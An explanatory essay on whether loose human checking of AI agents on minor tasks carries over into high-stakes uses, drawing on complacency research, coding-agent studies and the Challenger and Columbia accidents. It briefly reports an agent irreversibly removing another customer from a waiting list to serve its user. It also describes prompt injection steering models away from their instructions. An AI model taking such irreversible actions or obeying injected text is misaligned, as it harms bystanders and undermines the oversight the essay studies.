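# Do low-stakes uses of AI agents teach organizations habits that carry over to high-stakes uses?

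## The claim, and what would count as a habit carrying over

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing records, as well as giving answers. Deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025 and kept rising into 2026, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). Government agencies and the laboratories that sell agents mostly advise newcomers to try an agent on minor tasks first and move it to serious ones later.

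This is probably good advice for the most part, but it may have a side effect. On minor tasks it is reasonable to check an agent's work loosely or not at all. People who get used to that may go on checking loosely after the agent moves to work where an error would be serious. Checking here means any human effort that could catch an agent's error before it does harm, from reading a draft email to phoning a supplier about a bank account.

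### Agents and stakes

Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can plan and act. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* illustrates the difference with company travel. A question-answering chatbot can look up the travel policy and report it, while an agent can arrange a whole team offsite by finding venues, comparing costs and drafting an agenda, and can change its plan when a step fails. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) finds no consensus on a definition of agents, so its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the features that most of them share: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, toward a goal that a user has set.

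The stakes of a use are the loss that follows if an error goes through, counting its size, its reach and whether anyone can undo it. Having an agent book internal meetings is a low-stakes use, because if it picks the wrong hour, someone can move the meeting. Having an agent pay supplier invoices is a high-stakes use, because $200,000 sent to the wrong account may never be recovered. IMDA draws much the same contrast between financial transactions and summaries of internal meetings, and between sending email outside the organization and rescheduling a meeting.

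Stakes depend on the use, since the same agent can do both low-stakes and high-stakes work. People also can't judge the stakes from the name of the task. In an August notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what the user had asked for. The agent could not reverse the removal. A waiting list sounds like a small matter, but it may not have been one to the customer who was removed.

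IMDA treats risk as a product of how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. Stakes refer only to severity. Likelihood needs separate treatment because an agent can become more reliable while the loss from any single error stays the same.

### The advice to start small

The most official version of the advice comes from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is not quite consistent. In the introduction the agencies write that organizations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In the conclusion they tell organizations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026)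 announced the guidance on 1 May, it recommended both incremental deployment and a limit to low-risk tasks in one sentence.

An organization that uses agents "only" for low-risk tasks has no high-stakes use for a habit to carry over into, while one "beginning" with low-risk tasks is on a path to such a use. By July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had chosen the second approach, advising organizations to start with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope" and to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

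The AI laboratories' guidance is similar. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a help page for a product that lets the company's Claude model work with a user's files, browser and apps, compares the agent to a new colleague and suggests starting with lower-stakes tasks and building trust gradually. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* closes with the advice to start small and expand over time. It also recommends that a human oversee high-stakes actions such as large refunds and payments, but only "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows".

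So organizations eventually relax their checks because their confidence has grown, and an organization that starts small will draw at least part of that confidence from small tasks. None of these bodies recommends carelessness later on. Anthropic tells users to match their oversight to the stakes and to approve actions manually when a mistake would be hard to undo. The Five Eyes agencies want human approval before any high-impact action. IMDA warns that people who must approve an agent's actions all day may start approving them without proper review, and it recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. But that warning is about oversight weakening within one use, while the worry about carry-over is that oversight will already be weak when a high-stakes use begins.

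### When a check is worth its cost

Some of the loose checking on minor tasks is simply correct, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Let p be the chance that the agent makes an error, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the organization pays c and still suffers the errors that slip past, so its expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The check is cheaper when

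p × d × L > c.

Suppose that the agent errs 2% of the time, and that a check catches 70% of errors and takes a few minutes of somebody's time, worth $5. For a calendar mistake that costs $50, the expected saving from a check is 0.02 × 0.7 × $50, or $0.70, so it isn't worth checking. For a payment of $200,000, the expected saving is $2,800, far more than the check costs. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $357.

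Checking all of a thousand calendar entries costs an organization $5,000 and prevents $700 worth of trouble. Skipping checks on minor tasks is therefore not a fault in itself, and unchecked calendar entries alone are not evidence that an organization's oversight is getting worse.

The reasoning is older than AI. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* summarizes a rule from *Out of the Crisis*, by the quality-control theorist W. Edwards Deming, that under certain conditions the cheapest policy for incoming parts is to inspect all of them or none. One condition is that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves and that a bad part makes the product fail, so the final test finds whatever incoming inspection misses. An agent's work often has no such final test, and a payment to the wrong account goes through as smoothly as a payment to the right one.

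The $5 figure is also oversimplified. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, treats the cost of checking, rather than the frequency of errors, as the limit on deployment. Where checking costs much less than doing the work, as when software extracts fields from a form, a tool can pay for itself even if people review everything. It doesn't under full review when the work is mostly judgment, because checking then costs nearly as much as deciding. A proper check on a large payment might well cost $500 in staff time, but that is still less than $2,800, so the conclusion stands.

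The rule also assumes that p is known, which matters for the advice to start small. Organizations learn p partly by checking minor tasks, and one that rationally skips those checks learns very little. Spot checks on 50 of the thousand calendar entries would cost $250 and find, on average, less than one error. Using minor tasks to find out whether an agent is reliable is therefore in some tension with treating them as not worth checking. Anthropic leans toward finding out in its advice on scheduled tasks, which run while the user is away. It recommends beginning with low-risk tasks but reviewing the output after every run.

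### Carry-over as a counterfactual

Habits have carried over if an organization checks an agent less well in a high-stakes use than it would have without the earlier low-stakes use. For example, staff might let an agent run their calendars for six months and then let it handle payments. The size of the effect is the difference between how well they check the payments and how well they would have checked them if the agent had started handling payments on the same date without running calendars first.

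Checking can weaken without becoming less frequent. Suppose the accounts clerk still opens every payment request but now only glances at it, so that d falls from 0.7 to 0.1. Each check then saves $400 instead of $2,800, so the organization loses $2,400 of protection each time. Checking is still worthwhile because $400 is far above $5, and the log still shows a check on every payment.

Low-stakes use could also improve how people check an agent's high-stakes work. One reason the Five Eyes agencies give for phased deployment is that users come to understand an agent's limitations. A clerk who has seen an agent confuse two people with the same surname on a calendar may look more carefully at the payee's name on an invoice.

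An organization that was careless from the start can also look like a case of carry-over. The Five Eyes agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker later gets in through a low-risk tool and approves payments without setting off an alert. The company was lax about payments from the first day and would have been just as lax without any minor uses, so the scenario doesn't show habits spreading from low-stakes uses to high-stakes ones.

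The other is an agent that has become more reliable, perhaps because its developer has released a better model. Checking should then fall regardless of what came before. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a user should confirm an agent's progress through a multi-step task. When the agent gets at most 70% of steps right, the model places a confirmation at nearly every step. The number of confirmations drops quickly above 80%, and at 99% only one remains, at the end.

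An organization that checks less may defend itself on these grounds, but the checking rule sets a high bar. With d at 0.7 and c at $5, the organization is right to stop checking $200,000 payments only if the agent errs less than about once in 28,000 payments. At a 2% error rate, it errs once in 50. To establish the lower rate with 95% confidence, the organization would have to examine about 84,000 payments and find no errors. A few months of calendar entries without reported problems would fall far short of that, even if performance on calendars were evidence of performance on payments.

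Nobody can observe the same organization both with and without a period of low-stakes use, so evidence of carry-over has to come from other comparisons. A good experiment would randomly assign similar teams either to use the agent on minor tasks for a few months before it handled payments, or to start with payments. The experimenters would plant the same known errors in both groups' payments and count how many each group caught. A third group, required to check every minor task, would help separate the effect of loose checking from the effect of familiarity with the agent. Finding that one company checks its payments badly after a period of not checking its calendars is only weak evidence of carry-over.

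### What could carry over, and what has to happen

At least four things could carry over from low-stakes to high-stakes work. One is how closely people check what the agent does. A person who has stopped reading the agent's calendar entries may skim its payment requests too. Automation complacency is a drop in people's monitoring of an automated system that is usually right. Experimenters detect it by counting the failures people miss.

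A team can let its standards slip even while paying close attention. It may know that its policy requires a second reader and still stop using one because nothing has gone wrong. In her account of the *Challenger* disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described this pattern as normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known departure from a standard because nothing bad has followed.

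Trust is a belief about the agent, for instance that it is careful with details, and it may rest on tasks quite unlike the next one. Fixed arrangements, such as permissions, software settings and staffing, don't depend on what anyone believes or feels. Many agents send approval prompts, which are requests that a person allow the next action, and many offer an auto-approve setting that lets the agent act without them. A setting chosen for calendar work can still apply when the agent starts handling payments, and so can a decision to do without a reviewer.

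For any of this to vindicate the worry about starting small, four things have to be true together:

1. Checking relaxes on the minor tasks.
2. The relaxation lasts.
3. It crosses into serious work.
4. It does harm there, because an error gets through that people would otherwise have caught.

The easiest part of the claim to believe is that people relax their checks on minor tasks, but it proves the least, because checking less is reasonable when mistakes do little harm. It is less clear whether the relaxation lasts, since one embarrassing mistake may make everyone careful again. It is harder still to believe that the habit carries over to high-stakes tasks, because different people often handle calendars and payments. A payments clerk who never used the calendar agent has no habit to carry over, though a permission shared between the two uses could carry over anyway.

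Harm is the hardest to see, even where it is real. If 2% of payments contain errors, the clerk whose checks have declined from catching 70% of errors to catching 10% lets through 1.2 more errors per hundred payments. A company that makes five such payments a year would have one extra error about every seventeen years. Even with severe carry-over, it could go a decade without an erroneous payment, and its managers would reasonably think that starting small had worked.

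## How attention fades when an agent is usually right

Suppose an agent updates 50 customer records a day and gets 2% of them wrong. A clerk who reads an update has a 70% chance of spotting a mistake in it, so by reading all 50, the clerk finds about seven mistakes every ten days. When other work piles up, the clerk starts reading only one update in five and finds about seven mistakes every 50 days. The agent's error rate hasn't changed, but to the clerk it seems five times more reliable, which looks like a reason to read even less.

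Automation complacency is roughly the tendency to check a system's output less often when it is reliable, and so to miss more of the failures that remain. Psychologists were studying this problem in simulated cockpits decades before people began supervising AI agents.

### Monitoring a reliable machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people do several flight-simulation tasks at once. An automated system handled one task and sometimes failed, and participants had to notice when it did. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant-reliability automation were substantially worse at detecting failures than the others. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability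 varied.

So the failures were easy enough to see, but people missed them because they were busy with something else and the automation gave them no reason to keep checking it. Most offices resemble the version of the experiment in which people had other tasks, since whoever supervises the calendar agent is also answering email.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain complacency as a matter of attention. Someone with several tasks is likely to take attention away from one that a machine seems to be doing well. In the research they review, complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They find that attention also plays a central part in automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated aid even when it is wrong. Automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals, and neither training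 nor instructions prevent it. These findings give employers little reason to expect that a reminder or a second reviewer will keep checks careful.

These findings all concern attention fading within one job, so they don't show that people who stop watching one task will also stop watching the next.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they have no machine to trust. In 2005, the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes that result and lists later ones with driving hazards, baggage images and mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

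A higher miss rate can still mean fewer misses when targets are rare. In a thousand searches, missing 7% of 500 targets means 35 misses, while missing 30% of 10 targets means three. An agent that rarely errs is therefore still safer than one that often does, but each of its errors is more likely to get past the reviewer. In the checking rule, d (the chance that a check catches an error) falls as errors become rarer, so it is not a fixed property of the reviewer. This drop matters most where a single error would do great harm.

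Reviewers may miss rare errors in an agent's finished work even though it doesn't disappear, which might seem to make their job easier than a pilot's. Classic vigilance experiments used brief signals that a person could miss by looking away. But in medical screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays in view until the reader moves on, and readers still miss rare targets. One reason is that their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

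The effect is also hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, and only one improved detection of rare targets. That remedy, short bursts in which targets were frequent and searchers received feedback, also produced more false alarms.

Rewards for finding rare targets help, but when reward and frequency conflicted in the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, frequency had the stronger effect. This suggests that high stakes may not restore attention by themselves, although a laboratory reward is very different from having a company's money at stake.

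### When looking less is sensible

The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures don't prove complacency. Someone with other work to do should check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one, and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails, even if they divide their attention perfectly. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often that person should have checked, given the failure rate and the consequences of checking too little or too much, and then show that they checked less often.

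This seems right, and it also follows from the checking rule. It is a serious problem for the cockpit experiment, because a count of detected failures does not show how often people should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides the kind of benchmark Moray and Inagaki wanted, for a flight simulation with one automated task. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them worse.

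Two signs would suggest that a person overseeing an AI agent has become complacent, rather than choosing to skip checks to save effort. The first is being very sure that unchecked work is right, since someone who skips a check on purpose knows the work is unchecked and shouldn't be so sure. The second is missing an error that was both serious and easy to catch, since saving effort is a poor reason to miss one.

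### Thirty-six programmers and silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice when a coding agent is wrong. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills six short tasks each, in two rounds of three. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass automated checks before participants could hand it in, and the instructions warned them that those checks covered only basic functionality.

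Each round had three tasks. The agent wrote correct code for one, code with a silent defect (an error that passes the visible tests) for another, and code that failed the checks for the remaining one, with a comment explaining the problem. The order varied between participants. In one silent defect, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

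Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in round one and in 18 of 35 in round two. They went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those they only did something generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't see what it meant.

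Of the 43 misses, 34 (79%) came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. This is the best evidence here against the idea that participants were sensibly saving effort, because people who had knowingly taken a risk would have reported some doubt. Participants did have some idea that they had checked less, since they rated themselves less thorough on the defects they missed (3.49 on average, compared with 4.14 on those they caught). They also spent about half as long on the defects they missed (5.8 minutes, compared with 10.8).

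Before round two, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then did extra checks about as often as before, in 91% of tasks, but targeted them better and more often understood the results. One said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap in the questions. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, but it still suggests that attention can recover when people learn they have missed something.

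Such a recovery may not last long. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. If one success undoes the effect of a failure, users of an agent that is usually right will be inattentive almost all the time.

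But these samples are very small. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six, and one more catch would have raised the lower figure from 9.1% to 18%. The 9.1% is also oddly low, given that participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the round's visible failure. If a failure makes people more alert and a success then makes them less so, detection should fall back to about 39%, and it is hard to see why it would fall far below that. The researchers call the result suggestive, which seems fair for the general idea that alertness fades but too strong for the size of the drop.

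The agent's first attempt was also wrong on four of the six tasks, so the experiment can't show how a long run of good work affects a reviewer. Interviews the researchers held beforehand with 12 regular users of AI come closer to showing this. One user described examining a system's work at first and becoming "mindless" once it was clearly doing a good job. Another recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". Some let their checks lapse on purpose, while others noticed only afterwards.

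Several interviewees also said that they checked less when little was at stake, and one of the programmers gave the same reason after the experiment: "These tasks felt low stakes". The programmer expected to check more on a serious task. That may be true, and it would suggest that the habit of checking less doesn't carry over, but it is only the programmer's prediction.

### Approving what a coding agent does

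The largest body of data from outside the laboratory comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users turn on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

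Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and people who intervene less because an agent has improved are not being complacent. The company's internal figures fit this explanation. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

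The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it appears, though. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer reject actions there, so some interruptions may replace rejections. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. About a third supply missing context or corrections, but 17% happen because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because users already have enough help or want to take the next step themselves. The experienced users may also be unusual. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February was averaging about five a day.

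Claude Code users who keep the approval prompts accept 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

These percentages alone don't show whether users approve actions out of fatigue or good judgment. If 97 of every 100 requested actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are capable of saying no. They may be saving their attention for more important decisions, though they may also just find plans more interesting to read than commands.

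For the August post, Anthropic tested whether people were reading the prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is much better evidence of inattention than any approval rate. The command was dangerous, and the testers only had to read one prompt to notice it. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. But they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have risked nothing by clicking through quickly. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check.

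Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. The drop could reflect attention fading over an afternoon, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers all along. More importantly, about 83% of testers missed the command even early on. If 17% is the starting point, most of the problem was there before fatigue within the session had much chance to build up.

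In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' proposed changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall.

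Yu and colleagues favor habituation over rational trust as the explanation because, they argue, reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more changes but still inspect them as closely. This is doubtful, because a sensible reviewer inspects less closely when errors become rarer, as Moray and Inagaki argued. Reviewers also comment mostly when something needs fixing, so better code would attract fewer comments even from a reviewer who was reading just as carefully.

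Approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which is stronger support for Yu and colleagues' explanation. If the agents' code had improved during 2025, approval should have risen with the date. But reviewers could have learned which jobs to give an agent. The data also contain no direct measure of the code's quality, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out better code.

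They also found that among people who reviewed more than one agent's work, approval rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points for three agents and fell by about ten points for a fourth, which had very little data. Reviewers may therefore carry a more lenient attitude from one agent to the next, though apparently not to human colleagues. The comparison covers 75 reviewer-agent pairs and does not separate minor changes from risky ones.

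### Losing the ability to check

Even when it is sensible to check less on each occasion, doing so may cause harm that the checking rule leaves out. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has had when it fails and someone must take over. People who delegate their work to agents get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning results, and may never acquire the expertise that a good check requires.

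If this is right, it makes carry-over worse. A clerk who has stopped paying attention to calendar entries can start paying attention again when the agent moves to payments, but will still miss errors, however hard they look, if they have forgotten how to read an invoice or never learned.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, however, and Mitchell and colleagues draw much of their evidence from other kinds of automation, AI-assisted writing and users' own accounts. Skill mattered in the Python experiment, where beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. One interviewee complained of getting "rusty" from generating everything with AI. But participants who said that they often used AI agents were no worse at resolving defects than those who rarely did, whereas we would expect them to be worse if using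 agents quickly weakened the ability to check them. With only 36 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

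## How an uneventful record lowers the standard

Noticing an agent's errors doesn't help much if nobody minds them. A clerk may notice every time the calendar agent books the wrong room, but not correct it because the last dozen wrong rooms did no harm. The clerk is still paying attention, but the clerk or the clerk's employer now tolerates more errors than before.

Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger* is the best-known account of how standards slip. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died.

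### How NASA came to accept a known flaw

The two solid rocket boosters that helped lift the space shuttle off the ground were built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. On *Challenger*'s last flight, one joint failed to seal. The presidential commission that investigated found that O-rings had been getting damaged for years, and that NASA managers had gone ahead with the launch even though engineers at the booster contractor had objected to launching in the cold. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared repeatedly flying with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette. He thought NASA kept doing it because it had got away with it the last time.

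Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she started out with a similar view. She picked the case as an example of misconduct and chose the three most controversial apparent rule violations for close study, but none turned out to be a violation. In 1985, for instance, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters after serious O-ring damage, and a project manager waived it before every remaining flight. Under NASA's procedures, a launch constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that engineers had done the review and found grounds for an exception. The commission mistakenly took the waivers to mean that the manager had ignored the constraint.

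Vaughan went on to reconstruct nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters and found the same sequence repeating from launch to launch:

1. Engineers examined the boosters after a flight and found O-ring damage, which they treated as a sign of danger.
2. NASA formally acknowledged that the risk had gone up.
3. Engineers analyzed the damage.
4. Engineers and managers together formally declared it an acceptable risk.
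5. The shuttle flew again and came back safely.

When engineers first analyzed the damage, they set a numerical limit on how much was tolerable. After a successful flight, that limit became a precedent. Engineers then compared new damage with what they had already accepted, although the original design had allowed for none. When the shuttle returned despite worse damage, the limit rose again.

In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the damage didn't alarm people. If it appeared on one flight and not on the next few, engineers concluded that they had fixed it. If it came from unusual circumstances, they thought it unlikely to happen again. If it happened all the time, they took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

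The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a shuttle that sat through three nights of unprecedented cold before launching in January 1985. Hot gas then eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second, so the joint had nearly failed. Engineers realized they needed data on how O-rings behaved in the cold, but the work was repeatedly postponed, partly because such cold was unlikely to return to Florida. It returned a year later, and engineers still had no test data on the eve of the *Challenger* launch.

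People also judged how serious the problem was by what it had cost so far. One booster manager told Vaughan that parachutes took up far more of the working day than O-rings did. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA had to pay for another, whereas eroding O-rings had no serious economic consequences. This confuses the harm an error could do with what past errors have cost. An organization could easily make the same mistake about an agent, because its accounts record only the cost of past errors.

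Higher levels of review didn't help much. At the lowest level, engineers argued over thick packages of charts for a whole day, but the top review covered two pages in ten minutes. The senior reviewers relied on analysis from the people below them, so they mostly confirmed it. A second approver for an agent's payments would be in the same position if they saw only a one-line summary and the first approver's signature.

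### What had returned by the time of *Columbia*

In February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that several of NASA's practices from 1986 had returned: too little concern about equipment that deviated from expected performance, a silent safety organization, and schedule pressure.

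The shuttle's design, again, had not allowed for foam strikes at all. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, as Vaughan notes, and NASA had repeatedly called it an acceptable risk. NASA also began to give the problem milder official labels. Managers had classed each earlier loss of foam from the bipod ramp, a part of the tank, as an "in-flight anomaly". When a large piece came off in October 2002 and damaged a booster, they classed it as an "action" item, which was a lower status, and let the deadline for dealing with it slip until after *Columbia*'s flight. Before *Challenger*, NASA had likewise moved the booster joint to a less serious category, and it marked the problem as closed in its reporting system the month before the launch.

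The foam case also includes something close to carry-over, because managers applied a standard that was sensible for routine repairs to something that could destroy the shuttle. NASA expected launches to damage some of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and it had budgeted for replacing them from the start. When foam began damaging tiles, people treated this as part of the same maintenance problem, without thoroughly analyzing the hazard. They wrongly assumed that foam which only damaged tiles was no danger to the wing, and they never tested what would happen if a piece from the bipod ramp hit the wing's leading edge. While *Columbia* was in orbit, worried engineers asked for satellite images of the damage. Managers refused because they had decided the strike would only mean some repairs after landing.

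Tolerating some problems didn't make NASA's engineers careless in general, though. Over the same years, NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, because of faulty wiring and a cracked fuel duct, problems that could clearly lead to the loss of a shuttle. A company that lets calendar errors pass might similarly stay strict about anything that obviously threatens its bank account. The worry would then be limited to serious uses that look like minor ones.

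The board's findings aren't independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. The downgraded labels and missed deadlines are still documented.

A bigger problem is that we know the histories of both cases because they ended in disaster. NASA's engineering charts used the words "acceptable risk" for other shuttle parts throughout the program, and a document from before the first flight required engineers to decide whether each remaining risk was acceptable. Most of these decisions led to no accident, and many were presumably right. Every experimental vehicle has flaws, so an organization that refused to fly with any would never fly. Vaughan explains very well how a standard can drop without anyone deciding to lower it, but we can't learn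 from two disasters how often accepting a flaw leads to one.

They do give some idea of how long a lesson lasts. After seven people died on *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the joint, centralized its management, recorded anomalies so it could track them over time, and promised to put safety before schedule. Many of these improvements were later undone, so the accident didn't permanently restore the standard. Vaughan says the usual explanation is that attention fades as daily work resumes, but at NASA, budget cuts by the White House and Congress also played a part.

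### Near misses that reassure

The 1985 cold-weather launch was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, researchers at Georgetown University, have run experiments on how people respond to near misses.

In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors read one of three versions of a story, in which a project manager's decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They then rated the manager's performance. Participants gave the manager credit for being lucky, since their ratings were about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly different after a failure.

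In another set of studies, participants made the risky decision themselves. In one, they operated a simulated Mars rover and were given estimates of possible damage to its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, as Dillon and Tinsley show in their supplementary material. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley found that people who read the extra paragraph about near misses felt safer but didn't necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. A rover's survival through several storms could be evidence that storms are less dangerous than the manual claims, and so a reason to take more risk, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this doesn't explain the results well. People seem to have taken more risk at odds they didn't think had improved. If they did, showing a payments team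 the agent's error rate may not be enough to keep the team careful, since they could know the rate and still feel that nothing will happen.

The effect of a near miss also depends on how people see it. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) draws attention to a 2012 paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. They found that people underestimate later danger and take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost occurred. *Interpreting near misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety professionals, describes the same two views, that good work prevented the accident or that dumb luck did. It adds that people are far more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

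A harmless near miss can make people less cautious, but visible damage can prevent this. For *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) ran an experiment about a hurricane threat. They told some participants about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences, others about one with obvious bad consequences, and the rest about no near miss. People who heard about the harmless one were less likely to take protective measures than either of the other groups. They were more optimistic than the others, but no more fond of risk.

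This complicates the advice to start small, because an organization that starts with minor tasks will see many errors that hurt no one. If a calendar agent confuses two people with the same surname and invites the wrong one to lunch, the mistake is useful evidence that an agent handling payments could confuse two payees, but harmless errors like this also tend to make people feel safe.

The experiments mostly used written scenarios or simulations, in which participants had little to lose. People facing real danger may be less prone to complacency. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of coastal South Carolina, which Hurricane Bertha threatened in 1996 before striking North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran followed the same year. Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a second warning because the first came to nothing,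 but didn't find one.

Each experiment also involved only one type of hazard. People who heard about a hurricane near miss then made a decision about another hurricane. Nobody tested whether hearing about a harmless flood would make them careless about a hurricane, which would be closer to habits carrying over from agents that handle calendars to agents that handle payments.

### Rehberger's argument about AI

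In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable and safe when it is neither. A model doesn't always follow its instructions, especially under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Yet more and more systems let such output trigger consequential actions. These actions usually go well, and over time vendors and their customers become less cautious or drop human oversight altogether because "it worked last time". In Rehberger's view, they mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for good security.

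The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommended the essay and connected it to his own worry about prompt injection. He wonders whether anyone will care about it if no attack causes economic harm serious enough to make headlines. The near-miss experiments suggest that he has reason to worry, and *Columbia* suggests that even harm that makes headlines may not make people care for long.

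Rehberger seems right that a lack of successful attacks proves little. But "it worked last time" is much closer to Feynman's Russian roulette analogy than to Vaughan's account, which she wrote partly to show that Feynman was wrong. Willison likewise summarizes the idea as organizations getting away with ignoring safety protocols. This popular version goes back a long way in computer security. Schneier's 2016 essay *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* describes how "flagrant violations of procedure become normal" even though everyone involved knows better. One reader correctly objected in the comments that, in Vaughan's account, the engineers committed no flagrant violations and their decisions looked deviant only in hindsight.

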